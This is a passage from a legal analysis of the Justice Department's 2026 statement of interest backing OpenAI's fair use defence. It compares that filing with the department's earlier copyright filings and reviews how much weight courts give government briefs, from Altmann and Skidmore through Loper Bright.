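The government therefore asked for the same method both times, urging the Court in 2022 and Judge Stein in 2026 to judge each use separately. In 2022 that helped a photographer get paid for a single licence, but separating training from outputs would protect AI companies from having to pay for training at all. Samuelson's complaint about surprise has less force in New York, where the plaintiffs still had briefs to file.

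### The appeal the government seems to have missed

The government had a chance to give its view of AI training on appeal in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. It was the first case in which a federal appeals court could rule directly on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, according to Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025). The case drew more than twenty amicus briefs, MLex reports in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*.

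There is no sign that the government filed one of them or filed in any other appeal over AI training. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the New York statement was apparently the first time the federal government had directly entered the AI training cases.

Ross had to make the national security argument itself. In March 2026 it told the Third Circuit that the government relies heavily on AI models, that those models need training data, and that a finding of fair use was "paramount" to national security. It cited new filings by Anthropic in a dispute with the Defense Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The Justice Department made a similar argument for OpenAI less than six months later.

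*Ross* would have been an awkward case for the government to choose, because a rival research tool that writes nothing new has none of the creative benefits the department attributes to language models. That may be why the government stayed out, but this is a guess.

Because the department filed before Judge Stein had ruled, it also had much less evidence than the Solicitor General usually does. In *Google v. Oracle*, the government could draw on trial testimony, two jury verdicts and two appeals court opinions. In the OpenAI case, it took its account of how training works from the Times's complaint and one of Judge Stein's earlier opinions. It cited a slide in the court file for the claim that OpenAI tries to stop its models from reproducing articles.

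## Earlier statements of interest in copyright trials

The Justice Department had submitted filings in copyright trials before the OpenAI case. In 2006 it took the record companies' side in two lawsuits over music file-sharing. In 2009 and 2010 it objected to a settlement between Google and the publishing industry, in the same New York court that is hearing the OpenAI case. The department is not known to have argued in any of these filings about whether anyone's copying was fair use.

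### The file-sharing cases

In the 2000s, record companies sued thousands of people for sharing songs over peer-to-peer networks. Strangers could download any song in a user's shared folder, but the companies could rarely prove that a particular stranger had done so. They argued that they didn't need to, because making a song available was already a form of distribution.

The Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to distribute copies to the public "by sale or other transfer of ownership". It does not specify whether offering a copy counts as distribution. The previous statute, from 1909, used the words "publish" and "vend", and judges disagreed about how much Congress meant to change when it switched to "distribute".

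One of the main tests was *Elektra v. Barker*, in the Southern District of New York, where the defendant asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) filed an amicus brief supporting her on 23 February 2006. Six weeks later, Rebecca Martin, an assistant US attorney, told the judge that the Justice Department might file a statement of interest on "the scope of the distribution right". Recording Industry vs. The People, a blog that followed the record companies' lawsuits, reported the news in *US Department of Justice Says It May Want to File Papers* (2006).

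The department filed in support of the record companies, as did the film studios' trade association. A technology trade group disagreed, arguing that nobody infringes the distribution right unless a file actually reaches someone. According to EFF, the court ruled in March 2008 that an "offer to distribute" a song for further distribution may be enough to infringe. The judge did not decide EFF's argument about whether the distribution right covers only "material objects", because the defendant's lawyers had not raised it.

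That result favoured the side the government supported, but EFF's summary of the ruling does not mention the government's brief, and two other courts soon rejected the ruling's analysis. The case also shows that a judge can ignore an issue that only an outsider has raised. The department does not have that problem in New York, because OpenAI itself raised fair use as its main defence.

The other case, *Fonovisa v. Alvarez*, was before Judge Cummings in Abilene, Texas. Larry Alvarez asked him to dismiss the record companies' suit, and the government opposed the request. EFF had filed a brief there too, and the companies complained in their *Plaintiffs' Brief in Response to the Amicus Curiae Brief* that EFF wanted the court to rule that the distribution right "does not apply on the Internet". Neither the government's brief nor the ruling is easy to find today, so it is hard to tell whether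 the government helped the companies by filing.

The government had a fairly concrete reason to care about both cases because a narrow definition of distribution in a civil case could have made some criminal copyright charges harder to prove.

### The Google Books settlement

The department was far more involved in *Authors Guild v. Google*. Google began copying books from research libraries in 2004 and had scanned more than 12 million by 2011, millions of them still in copyright. Authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 over the scans and the snippets it showed in search results. Google's main defence was fair use. In October 2008, before the court ruled on that defence, the two sides proposed a settlement.

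Under the settlement, Google could go well beyond showing snippets and sell individual books, subscriptions to the whole collection, and advertising. It would pay 63% of the revenue to copyright owners through a new Book Rights Registry. Google would need the owner's permission to display an in-print book, but it could sell an out-of-print book unless the owner objected. Many out-of-print books are "orphan works", whose owners nobody can find, and owners who didn't know about the settlement couldn't object to it.

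A class action settlement binds people who took no part in negotiating it, so Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to decide whether it is fair. By 2009 both sides wanted Judge Denny Chin to approve this settlement, so any opposition had to come from unhappy class members or from outside the case.

The department approached the court first. According to the American Booksellers Association, William Cavanaugh of the Antitrust Division wrote that the government had "reached no conclusions" but thought the deal needed further inquiry. Judge Chin gave the government until 18 September to file its views and allowed it to speak at the hearing. Bharara and Clopper (2009), the US Attorney in Manhattan and his assistant, cited that order in the letter they sent with the statement. They also told the judge that the government's concerns had grown to include copyright law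 and class actions.

#### What the department objected to

In its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2009), the U.S. Department of Justice praised the aim of bringing millions of forgotten books back to readers, but asked Judge Chin to reject the Google Books settlement as proposed. Its longest argument was about class actions. The department thought the authors and publishers who had sued could settle claims about scanning and snippets, which were the subject of the lawsuit, but that it was much harder to justify licensing books for Google's future products on behalf of absent copyright owners.

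The department also saw a conflict of interest within the class. If the owner of an out-of-print book did not come forward within five years, the Registry would use the book's earnings to cover its own costs and then share the rest among registered owners. Those owners would therefore profit when others did not come forward. The largest publishers, meanwhile, were likely to negotiate separate deals with Google for their own books. The department suggested fixing this by letting Google sell an out-of-print book only if its owner opted in.

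The department started from the principle that copyright owners generally have the right to control whether and how others use their work. It cited Marybeth Peters, then the Register of Copyrights, who had told Congress that the settlement would change the traditional understanding of that right. The department thought Congress should normally decide on a change affecting millions of works.

The department had not finished its antitrust investigation and did not claim that the deal broke the law. It worried that competing publishers had jointly agreed on a royalty rate, a formula for default retail prices and a 40% cap on discounts, and that only Google would be able to sell orphan works. A rival could get the same rights only by copying books on a huge scale, waiting for a class action and settling it on similar terms, which the department did not want to encourage.

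The parties revised the settlement in November 2009. They removed a clause about unspecified future uses, cut the number of foreign books and created a fiduciary to look after unclaimed works. The U.S. Department of Justice welcomed these changes in its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (February 2010), but still called the settlement "a bridge too far" because it would let Google sell whole books as a result of a lawsuit about snippets.

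The second statement also raised a new objection, that the settlement would let Google sell older books whose digital rights were disputed, while its competitors would still have to work out who owned each one. Authors and publishers often disagreed about who owned these rights because their contracts predated e-books. The settlement divided the money between them by formula, with authors receiving 65% of the owners' share for most out-of-print books published before 1987 and half for later ones. In case Judge Chin disagreed with the department about his power to approve the deal, it proposed safeguards, including a two-year wait before Google could sell an out-of-print book without permission.

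#### How far Judge Chin followed

Judge Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc*, refused to approve the settlement on 22 March 2011, more than a year after the hearing. His views on the class action issues were very close to the government's. He quoted its description of the deal as "an attempt to use the class action mechanism" for future business, and found that the deal failed both legal tests the department had discussed. He ended by urging the parties to switch to an opt-in settlement, citing the department's statement for the idea. The Laboratorium's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion* (2011), a law blog post, treats this reasoning about Rule 23 as the core of the decision.

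Judge Chin used only part of the department's antitrust argument. He quoted the 2009 statement on Google's exclusive hold over orphan works and added that the deal could strengthen Google in online search, as the department had warned. He listed the complaint about joint pricing among the objections but did not analyse it. The department had also asked for a searching inquiry into whether copyright owners knew of the settlement, but he was satisfied with 1.26 million individual notices in 36 languages.

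LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* concludes that the opinion agrees "in large measure" with the department. That is fair, but agreement doesn't show how much the department influenced the result. The court received about 500 submissions, most of them opposed to the settlement, and some 6,800 class members opted out. Judge Chin also drew on arguments from Amazon, Microsoft, the French and German governments, and academic authors represented by Pamela Samuelson, who would later criticise the government's role in *Warhol*. His concern that the deal might transfer copyrights without their owners' consent relied on a section of the Copyright Act that neither government statement cited. He might well have rejected the settlement without hearing from the department.

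#### Google Books and OpenAI compared

The Justice Department viewed large-scale copying less favourably in 2010 than in 2026. In 2010 it contrasted Google with Amazon, which had obtained permission before scanning and had built a library of about three million digital titles. It called the idea that a competitor should copy books en masse to provoke a settlement "poor public policy". In the OpenAI case it warned that paying for licences would hold American companies back. The department relied on the Register of Copyrights in 2009 but told the court in 2026 to give the Register's view no deference.

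In both cases the department said Congress should make any big change to copyright law. In the Google case, the existing rule was that a company needs permission to sell somebody's book, and Google wanted an exception. In the OpenAI case, the department says that existing law already allows training and that copyright owners are asking for the change. Leaving the matter to Congress therefore helped copyright owners in the Google case but would help AI companies now.

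These positions can be reconciled because the settlement was about selling entire books, which nobody defended as fair use. Google's lawyer told Judge Chin that the company would not have tried to defend such sales that way. The department came closest to addressing the merits of fair use in 2010, when it remarked in passing that Google's original search project had stayed within "colorable 'fair use' grounds". A colorable defence is one that a lawyer can plausibly argue but that may still lose, and the department did not say whether this one should succeed.

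Google's defence succeeded after the settlement failed. The department now relies on the Second Circuit's 2015 ruling in that lawsuit as one of its main authorities in support of OpenAI, though neither of the statements it filed in the case had argued for that outcome.

### Cases about the constitutionality of copyright law

The department has entered other music piracy cases to defend an act of Congress against a constitutional challenge. In 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sought to make Verizon identify an internet customer through a subpoena under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which let copyright owners demand a name without a judge's order. According to Hits Daily Double's *DOJ Backs RIAA in Copyright Suit*, the department supported the subpoena while a federal judge was considering whether the law was constitutional.

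A better-known example is *Sony v. Tenenbaum*. Record companies had sued Joel Tenenbaum, a student, for sharing songs, and he argued that the damages the Copyright Act allows were unconstitutionally high. In March 2009 the department filed a 31-page brief in the trial court. According to a post on the technology blog Blown to Bits (2009), the department urged the judge to avoid the constitutional question if she could and rejected all of Tenenbaum's constitutional arguments.

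The U.S. Department of Justice (2011) continued the argument on appeal. In its reply brief, it asked the First Circuit to send the case back so that the trial court could first consider lowering the award under ordinary legal rules. If the First Circuit did decide the constitutional question, the department wanted it to apply an old Supreme Court test for statutory penalties instead of the newer, stricter one for punitive damages. The department also argued that people who share music over peer-to-peer networks are liable for the full range of damages in the Copyright Act.

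That last argument concerned what the Copyright Act means as well as whether it was valid, so the two kinds of filing overlap a little. But the government had entered the case because someone had challenged a federal statute, and administrations of either party normally defend those. Such cases are therefore weak evidence of how often the department volunteers an opinion on whether a company's copying was legal.

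People suspected the Justice Department of favouring an industry long before the OpenAI filing. In 2009, the complaint was that the government was too close to copyright owners. Intellectual Property Watch's *President Obama Backs RIAA in Online File Sharing Case* (2009) reports that consumer and library groups wrote to President Obama that spring, pointing out that two of the department's most senior officials had "represented the recording industry in litigation for many years".

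### What was new in 2026

The table leaves out the constitutional cases.

| Filing | Issue | Side the government took | Invited? | Stage | Signed or sent by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fonovisa v. Alvarez* (2006) | Distribution right in file-sharing | Record companies | Unclear | Motion to dismiss | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Elektra v. Barker* (2006) | Distribution right in file-sharing | Record companies | No, the government wrote to the judge | Motion to dismiss | US Attorney's office in Manhattan sent the first letter | An offer to distribute may infringe |
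| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2009) | Class action, copyright and antitrust problems in a settlement | Against the settlement | The judge gave permission after the government wrote to the court | Settlement approval | Antitrust Division and US Attorney in Manhattan | The parties rewrote the deal |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2010) | The same problems in the amended settlement | Against the settlement | Follow-up to the 2009 filing | Settlement approval | Antitrust Division and US Attorney in Manhattan | Judge Chin rejected the deal |
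| *In re OpenAI* (2026) | Fair use in AI training | OpenAI | No, and the government did not ask permission | Three days before summary judgment motions | Associate Attorney General's office and Civil Division | Undecided |

The 2026 filing appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases, as Lowenstein Sandler and Insurance Journal both noted. But in *Barker*, twenty years earlier in the same court, the department had already used a statement of interest to take a side on what the Copyright Act means. Bartholomew calls the 2009 Google statement the first antitrust statement of interest, which is consistent with these older cases because they had nothing to do with antitrust.

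The OpenAI filing is the only one of these statements known to argue the merits of fair use, and the only one to support the party accused of copying. In the file-sharing cases, the department backed the copyright owners. In the Google case, it opposed a settlement that both sides wanted, partly to protect owners who had no part in negotiating it.

The court also had a greater need for an outside view in the Google case. Judge Chin had to protect millions of absent class members from a settlement that neither side would criticise, and the department had an open antitrust investigation into the settlement. In the OpenAI case, each side is already challenging the other's arguments.

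The department justified its right to file in a footnote citing *Gil* (the supermarket website case), a challenge to the ban on transgender troops, and a whistleblower suit, but not the older copyright filings. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) includes a copy of the brief. The US Attorney in Manhattan, whose office took part in both *Barker* and the Google case, did not sign the brief.

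There could be earlier examples that nobody has noticed, because the gaps in the records that limited Zapana's count also affect copyright cases. The Justice Department's page of antitrust statements would not include a filing like the one in *Barker*. Music licensing disputes are a likely place to find more, because they often combine copyright with antitrust, though a filing about the price of a licence would not necessarily address fair use.

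For these reasons, "first known" is the safest description of the department's fair use argument in a trial court. A forgotten brief from the 1980s or 1990s could still turn up, though a recent one is less likely to have gone unnoticed because copyright lawyers follow fair use cases closely.

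## What weight the law gives the government's view

Section 517 lets the Justice Department send a lawyer to court, but no statute specifies how much weight a judge should give the lawyer's views. Judges have decided that themselves, and the weight depends mainly on the question the government is addressing. They accept the government's word on who is a diplomat, but they owe its brief no more than a careful reading when the question is what an act of Congress means. Most of the department's filing in the OpenAI case interprets the Copyright Act.

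### Treaties, diplomats and foreign states

Courts defer to the government most in foreign relations, where the Constitution gives the president a leading role. When the State Department certifies that someone is an accredited diplomat, courts treat the point as settled. The government's interpretation of a treaty gets the next most deference. In *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a treaty's meaning, as understood by the agencies that negotiated and enforce it, is "entitled to great weight", though not conclusive. The executive branch negotiated the text with the other country and has to deal with that country if an American court reads it differently.

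For a long time judges gave similar weight to the government's views on lawsuits against foreign states. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had "consistently" deferred to the executive on whether to hear such cases, going back to *The Schooner Exchange*. In 1952 the State Department announced that it would stop supporting immunity for foreign states' commercial dealings, and judges kept following its suggestions under the new policy. The results were uneven because diplomatic considerations sometimes influenced the department, and judges had to guess from its earlier decisions when it made no suggestion. Congress replaced this system in 1976 with the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA), which set out legal rules and left the courts to apply them.

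Judges deferred to the government on immunity partly because Congress had given them no rules to apply. In copyright, by contrast, judges have had a statute to apply since 1790, and they developed fair use themselves before Congress wrote it into the current act.

### Foreign policy, one case at a time

The government also files statements warning that a lawsuit could damage relations with another country. The Supreme Court's best-known guidance on such statements is a footnote in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a suit over the abduction of a Mexican doctor for trial in the United States. Justice Souter mentioned the possibility of "case-specific deference to the political branches", though he did not need to apply it. His example was a group of class actions accusing companies of aiding apartheid in South Africa. The South African government had objected that the suits interfered with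 its truth and reconciliation process, and the US government agreed. Souter saw a strong argument for giving "serious weight" to the executive's view of how such a case affects foreign policy.

The apartheid cases showed that a judge can give the government's view serious weight and still let a case proceed. Like the OpenAI suits, they had been brought together before one judge in Manhattan. The department filed a statement of interest in 2003, warning of serious harm to American interests if the litigation continued. A judge dismissed the cases the next year, mainly on other grounds, but the Second Circuit revived part of the litigation in 2007. In April 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin let claims proceed against several companies, including Ford, General Motors and IBM. She considered the government's concerns but did not think they required dismissal. South Africa dropped its objection later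 that year. The remaining claims eventually failed for a different reason, after the Supreme Court narrowed the reach of the statute behind them.

The government did better in a case about property taken from Austrian Jews in the Nazi era, which the Second Circuit decided in 2006. The court noted that the Supreme Court had not decided how much deference the executive deserves on questions of jurisdiction over a foreign state, and took up the question. The United States had agreed with Austria in 2001 to set up a compensation fund, which could not pay anyone until the lawsuit ended. The judges deferred to the government's statement urging dismissal, largely because the suit was blocking an agreement the president had already made.

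The department has no comparable agreement to cite in the OpenAI case. It warned about competition from foreign adversaries, but it did not name a treaty or negotiation that a ruling for the Times would disrupt. No foreign government is a defendant, either. A general concern about the country's position in the world is much less connected to diplomacy than the Austrian fund was.

### The meaning of a statute

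The leading case on the government's view of a statute is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004). Maria Altmann, who had fled Austria after the Nazi takeover, sued in California to recover six Gustav Klimt paintings that had belonged to her uncle. The justices had to decide whether the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA), passed in 1976, applied to what Austria and its national gallery had done in the 1940s.

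The government said it did not, at least for claims about stolen property. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* claimed a "substantial interest in the proper construction" of the act, and three State Department lawyers, including the legal adviser, put their names to it. Six justices rejected the government's reading.

Near the end of the opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that the issue was a "pure question of statutory construction", which is for judges to decide, so the government's views were "of considerable interest to the Court" but "merit no special deference". If the government instead gave its opinion on the consequences of suing a particular country over particular acts, he wrote, that opinion "might well be entitled to deference" as a judgment about foreign policy. He did not decide whether it should get any under the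 FSIA.

The same government lawyers could file two briefs in one lawsuit and have the court treat them differently. A judge should read both with interest, but when the lawyers explain a statute, they have to win on the strength of their argument. Their very good record in the Supreme Court, which *The Solicitor General Unbound* (Solimine, 2013) describes, does not entitle them to deference.

The justices disagreed about how much courts should welcome the foreign policy briefs. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, cited section 517 as authority for statements urging a court to dismiss a case, for example because a federal claims commission or another forum offers a better and exclusive remedy. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, feared that foreign governments would press the executive to step in and that private plaintiffs would get inconsistent results. Neither suggested that courts should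 give special weight to the government's reading of statutes.

*Altmann* is a difficult precedent for the department. The State Department supported the government's brief in that case, which dealt with foreign states, a subject on which judges had deferred to the executive for well over a century. The Court gave that brief no special deference on the meaning of a statute, and a brief about newspapers, novels and the Copyright Act has a weaker claim to it. Stevens also relied on *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), an asylum case. The immigration service was then part of the Justice Department and administered the asylum law in dispute, but the Court decided for itself what the law meant.

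### From Skidmore to Loper Bright

Separate rules govern the views of an agency that Congress has put in charge of a statute. They start with *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), in which workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights spent on call as firefighters. The official who administered the federal wage law had published a bulletin on waiting time. In an amicus brief, he added that the men's sleeping and eating time should not count as work but the rest of their on-call time should.

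Justice Jackson wrote that an agency's views do not bind a judge but can provide guidance because they come from experience. In a passage quoted by the law firm Finnegan, he said their weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, whether its reasoning is valid, whether it has been consistent, and anything else that gives its view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Lawyers often call this *Skidmore* deference, but "weight" is the better word because a judge who finds an argument persuasive is not really deferring to anyone.

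The Supreme Court went much further in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), holding that judges had to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it, even if they preferred another. According to K&L Gates' *A Year After Loper Bright* (2025), the theory was that Congress had implicitly given the agency that choice by leaving the statute ambiguous.

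The Court soon made clear that an agency could not get this treatment just by having a lawyer state its view in court. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), hospitals challenged a Medicare rule that cut their payments retroactively. The government asked the justices to defer to its reading of the Medicare law, but they refused to defer to "agency litigating positions that are wholly unsupported by regulations, rulings, or administrative practice". Congress gives power to the official who runs a programme, not to the lawyer who defends it, and a lawyer may adopt a reading because it will win the case.

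Under *Bowen*, some government briefs can still carry weight. The wage official in *Skidmore* gave part of his view in a brief, but he also had a published bulletin and years of inspections to support it. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Labor Department had set out its position in both a letter and a brief. Justice Scalia called *Skidmore* deference "an anachronism", and Justice Breyer replied in dissent that courts may pay particular attention to an expert agency's "specialized experience" even when the agency is not using a power to make law. In *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a customs office's tariff ruling did not qualify for *Chevron* deference but might still earn weight under *Skidmore*.

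The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the government's observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that federal law requires judges to use their "independent judgment" about an agency's authority. They can no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, as Mondaq's *Post-Loper Bright, Courts Differ on How to Handle Skidmore* explains. The decision left *Skidmore* in place. Roberts cited it with approval and wrote that an agency's view may be especially useful if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since.

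*Skidmore*'s remaining force in practice is less certain. A year after *Loper Bright*, appeals courts were giving agencies different amounts of leeway, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025). Craig (2025), a law professor at the University of Kansas, also found lower courts diverging. Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, argue that *Skidmore* has gone from marginal to central. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) emphasizes more the Supreme Court's insistence on independent review in the term after *Loper Bright*.

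The Second Circuit seems to take that independence seriously. *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases* (Renshaw, Hacker and Keating, 2026) describes an early and significant use of *Loper Bright* in litigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which administers the laws it enforces. These disagreements would do little to help the Justice Department in a copyright case, because they concern agencies that Congress has charged with administering a statute.

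### The Justice Department and the Copyright Office

The Justice Department does not administer the Copyright Act, so it has no regulation, ruling or administrative practice on fair use to offer under *Bowen*. Roberts wrote that the views of "those responsible for implementing particular statutes" can help a judge. The department does prosecute criminal infringement, but in *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Supreme Court said it had never held that the government's reading of a criminal statute deserves any deference.

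The department could answer that the White House had already stated the same belief in its March framework, which makes the position look less like one invented for this lawsuit. But the framework left the issue to the courts, so it would be odd to treat the framework as an administrative ruling on fair use.

The Copyright Office's views have a better claim to weight than the Justice Department's. Section 701 of the Copyright Act requires the Register to advise Congress and to give "information and assistance" on copyright to federal agencies and the judiciary. Finnegan sees some tension between *Loper Bright* and Congress's wish for the office to guide the courts. The tension is mild as long as *Skidmore* remains good law, because it lets judges consider the office's advice without being bound by it.

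The Copyright Office also deals with fair use regularly. Every three years it recommends exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, and it often has to consider whether the proposed uses are fair. It asked for public comments for its study of AI and received more than 10,000, while the Justice Department carried out no similar consultation before it filed.

Still, courts treat the Copyright Office's views as arguments to be tested. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court said the office's manual of practices "at most" merits weight under *Skidmore*. The Second Circuit had already rejected one of the office's views in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about a cable company's remote video recorder that held each piece of a programme in temporary memory for about a second. In a 2001 report, the office had said that data counts as a copy if it lasts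 long enough for someone to copy it. The judges assumed that the report deserved *Skidmore* weight but rejected its reading because it made part of the statute's definition pointless.

The report in that case closely resembles the AI study, since both are policy reports on how copyright applies to a new technology. Judge Stein could likewise take the office's dilution theory seriously but reject it if he finds the reasoning weak.

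In *WPIX v. ivi* (2012), the Second Circuit accepted the Copyright Office's long-held view that internet services do not qualify for the compulsory licence Congress created for cable systems. A start-up that streamed broadcast television over the internet had claimed that licence. The judges cited *Chevron*, but according to the Daily Journal's *Copyright after Loper Bright*, they also examined the statute's text and history themselves and found the office persuasive under *Skidmore*. If so, the case would probably come out the same way today.

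The Second Circuit has also used the Copyright Office's work since *Loper Bright*. In *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran*, decided in November 2024, a company that owned a share of the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" accused Ed Sheeran of copying the song. The judges had to decide whether the copyright covered Gaye's recording or only the sheet music sent to the office in 1973. They began with the 1909 Copyright Act, which required a "complete copy" of a musical work, and contrasted this with the Act's looser rules for films and art. They quoted the office's 1967 manual, which limited protection to the material the owner had deposited, only after this.

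The royalty company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the old act did not address the issue and that the panel had "improperly deferred" to the manual in violation of *Loper Bright* (Structured Asset Sales, 2025). Sheeran opposed review (Moreno, 2025). The justices declined the case in June 2025 without giving a view. The company's objection is not very convincing, because the panel had reached its reading from the statute before it turned to the manual.

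The AI study has weaknesses that the older manual did not. The judges in the *Sheeran* case could cite a decades-old practice, whereas the dilution theory was new when the office endorsed it. The office also released the study as a "prepublication" version, as Lowenstein Sandler notes. The Copyright Office is better placed than the Justice Department to advise a court on copyright, but its argument on dilution may not be the stronger one.

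### Whether Loper Bright applies to the department too

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) correctly cited *Loper Bright* to show that Judge Stein doesn't have to follow the Register on dilution. But it did not mention *Skidmore*, so a reader of the footnote could easily think that the study deserves no weight, which *Loper Bright* did not hold.

If judges must decide for themselves what the fair use statute means, they are no more bound by the Justice Department's reading than by the Register's. *Loper Bright* affected the Copyright Office more than the department, because courts had sometimes given the office *Chevron* deference, while the department had no claim to such deference in copyright.

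The department asked Judge Stein to accept its arguments but never asked him to defer to its reading of the law. A lawyer can fairly make arguments to a judge while telling him to defer to nobody, so the department was not being hypocritical. There would be an inconsistency only if OpenAI treated the brief as authoritative because the United States had filed it.

The department might find some support in the passage it cited, where Roberts wrote that "careful attention to the judgment of the Executive Branch" may help a judge. The department plainly speaks for the executive. The Copyright Office, however, is part of the Library of Congress, and Perlmutter's lawsuit over her removal raises the question of which branch she worked for. But Roberts was discussing how judges should decide whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and nobody in the OpenAI case is challenging an agency's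 authority.

*Loper Bright* poses a technical difficulty for both sides because it interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs lawsuits over agency actions, and the Times is suing private companies. Judges would probably reason the same way in a private suit. But *Altmann* is the more direct authority on Justice Department briefs, and it settled the matter twenty years before *Loper Bright*.

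The department's remark about the Register's removal adds little. She was in office when the study came out, and her later dispute with the president does not make the study's reasoning better or worse.

### Fair use and the facts of each case

Even a respected agency would have trouble claiming deference on fair use, which the Supreme Court called a mixed question of law and fact in *Google v. Oracle*. A jury may have to settle underlying facts, such as whether the copying harmed the market for the original. The judge then decides whether those facts amount to fair use, a legal question that an appeals court reviews afresh.

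The executive has no obvious role in either part. The parties supply the evidence and can question each other's witnesses about it, but they cannot question a brief in the same way. Courts decide the legal part, as Congress intended. When Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act in 1976, a House committee said in its report that courts "must be free to adapt the doctrine to particular situations". The department quoted the report in its brief (in the copy published by The Intercept) to show that fair use is flexible, but the committee left judges to adapt it.

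Whether dilution counts as market harm at all is a more general question. Judge Stein can decide it without looking at anyone's sales figures, and his answer could matter in every AI training case. An outsider's brief can be most useful on a question like this, but it is also the closest to a "pure question of statutory construction," on which the government gets no special deference under *Altmann*.

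In *Munro v. Copyright Office* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the office's refusal to register a man's design as a proper use of its discretion. He had sought a new hearing because of *Loper Bright*, but the court said that decision was about interpreting ambiguous statutes and did not help someone challenging how the office had applied settled principles to his own work. An agency can thus keep some discretion when Congress has given it a decision to make, but Congress has not asked the Copyright Office or the Justice Department to decide whether OpenAI's copying was fair.

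*Skidmore* suggests one qualification. It also involved applying a law to particular facts, and the wage official's view was useful because he had seen how employers in many workplaces handled waiting time. The Copyright Office might similarly help a judge understand how licensing markets develop. The Justice Department would need comparable experience for its view to be useful in the same way.

### Facts the executive may know better

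The best argument for giving the filing some weight is that the executive knows about national security, and judges listen to it on such facts. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court relied on naval officers' judgment about the need for sonar training when it lifted restrictions meant to protect whales. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it gave weight to the government's conclusion that even peaceful help for terrorist groups makes them more dangerous. Roberts also wrote in *Loper Bright* that an agency's reading of a statute can be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

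In both security cases, officials gave sworn statements. The Navy's came from senior officers, and a State Department official explained how terrorist groups use outside support. Only Justice Department lawyers signed the OpenAI filing, and they cited executive orders and the Government Accountability Office's warning. Nobody from the Defense Department or an intelligence agency explained how a ruling on newspaper articles would affect their work. A detailed statement from such an official would deserve far more respect than the general warning in the filing.

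Judge Stein would also need a reason to connect security with fair use. He could accept that the country needs strong AI companies and that licence fees would slow them down, and still find that this has little bearing on whether the copying was transformative or replaced the originals. Sag, who broadly supports the filing, would be surprised if a court cited such policy concerns as its reason for reading the fair use statute a certain way, but he thinks judges might take account of them "below the surface". That influence would be hard to rule out, and hard for an appeals court to correct, because it would never appear in the opinion.

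National security would be more relevant to a dispute over remedies. In its original complaint, the Times asked for the destruction of models trained on its work. If it won and still wanted that, Judge Stein would have to consider the public interest before issuing an injunction, as the Supreme Court did in *Winter*. The executive branch could then tell him which government systems rely on OpenAI's models and what would happen if those models were destroyed. The department discussed remedies only in a footnote and gave him no such information.

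## How often courts side with the government after a statement

Judges don't have to defer to a statement of interest, but they may still agree with it. In antitrust, the only field with a detailed count, slightly less than half of the outcomes matched what the Justice Department wanted. The department reports a much higher rate, mainly because it counts unclear results differently. Neither count measures how often a statement changed a judge's mind.

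### Three ways of counting

Bartholomew compared the department's position with the outcome in antitrust cases from 2009 to 2022. She counted a match whenever the judge did what the department wanted, such as refusing to dismiss a suit, even if the judge gave different reasons. Judges sided with the department by this measure in 19 of 41 cases (46.34%) and went against it in six (14.63%). The other 16 cases (39.02%) fitted neither description.

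She writes of 40 cases, but her percentages fit 41 and two of her charts add up to 39. A single case moves the success rate by more than two percentage points, and she thought there were too few cases for firm conclusions. Her examples of outright rejection are the Minnesota power-line case and the McDonald's case, where the judges refused to consider the statements and did not decide whether the department was right about the law.

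In October 2019 MLex published a count of the briefs filed since Makan Delrahim took over the Antitrust Division two years earlier. MLex included appeals and four Supreme Court cases, and scored each brief separately, so one lawsuit could appear several times. Courts had not yet ruled on 13 of the 32 briefs. A department spokesperson gave MLex the division's own tally of seven wins, no losses and five cases in which it had "successfully avoided a negative outcome".

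| Count | Resolved | Government's view prevailed | Court disagreed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartholomew, 2009–2022 | 41 | 19 (46%) | 6 (15%) | 16 (39%) |
| MLex, 2017–2019 | 19 | 8 (42%) | 5 (26%) | 6 (32%) |
| Antitrust Division, 2017–2019 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 0 | 5 (42%), all "avoided" |

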